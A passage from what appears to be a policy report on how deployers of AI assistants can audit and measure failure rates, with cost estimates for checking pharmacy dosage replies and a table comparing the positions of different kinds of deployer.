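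The deployer usually chooses and pays the auditor. A participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust compliance checks that companies carry out internally or through an unregulated audit market. Singapore's pilot required outside testers, but customers could not use its published summary to compare applications. An audit gives outsiders more reason to trust a deployer if the auditor chooses the sample and has the right to publish an unfavourable result.

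### Which deployers are best placed

Measuring failures costs less per conversation when volume is high. Reading the 3,000 dosage conversations that the pharmacy needs would cost about £6,000. If the pharmacy keeps each version for three months, this adds 0.2p to the cost of each conversation at a million conversations a month, or 20p at 10,000 a month.

At 10,000 conversations a month, only 3,000 conversations over the three months are about doses, so the pharmacist would have to read all of them. At or below that volume, she might as well check every dosage reply before it goes out. As volume rises above that, measuring becomes steadily cheaper than checking every reply. High-volume deployers still have to pay for the measurement, and they can harm many more people if they don't.

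Failures are easier to recognise in some sectors than in others. Pan and colleagues point out that programming tools can check their code by compiling and running it, whereas feedback on an agent that handles insurance approvals may arrive weeks later, as a financial loss or a delayed treatment. Pharmacies, law firms and hospitals employ people who can spot a wrong answer, but a start-up that offers medical or legal advice without such staff has to pay outside experts to judge every test.

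Larger companies can staff testing more easily, but the evidence for this is thin. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, most of the six companies that fed A/B test results back into their products had reached large-scale use. Van der Maden and colleagues heard similar complaints from a five-person start-up and a large enterprise, although they didn't systematically compare companies by size. Microsoft's teams had tools and data scientists that most deployers lack, but they still argued about what counted as a bug.

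| Deployer | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Large pharmacy or bank | High volume, experts on staff, business to lose | Lawyers may discourage written failure rates; competitors may launch sooner |
| Government information service | High volume, no rivals for sales, some tradition of publishing results | May lack technical staff; ministers may dislike bad figures |
| Company with an internal helpdesk assistant | Employees can report errors, and a person is usually there to check | Employees may stop checking; managers may see little reason to measure |
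| Small clinic | Clinicians can read every reply before it goes out | Too few conversations to measure a rare failure |
| Start-up selling health advice to the public | Can change its product quickly | No experts on staff, little time or money, and customers who can't judge the advice |

GOV.UK Chat is close to the best case in the table, because the Government Digital Service had the volume of use, employed people who knew the published guidance and released accuracy scores that included a disappointing 76%. The start-up is in the worst position, especially if it grows from a few hundred users to several hundred thousand before it hires anyone who can recognise a dangerous answer. Customers would struggle to notice its failures, and it might not have the money to compensate those who did. It would also have the strongest commercial reason to launch before finding those failures.
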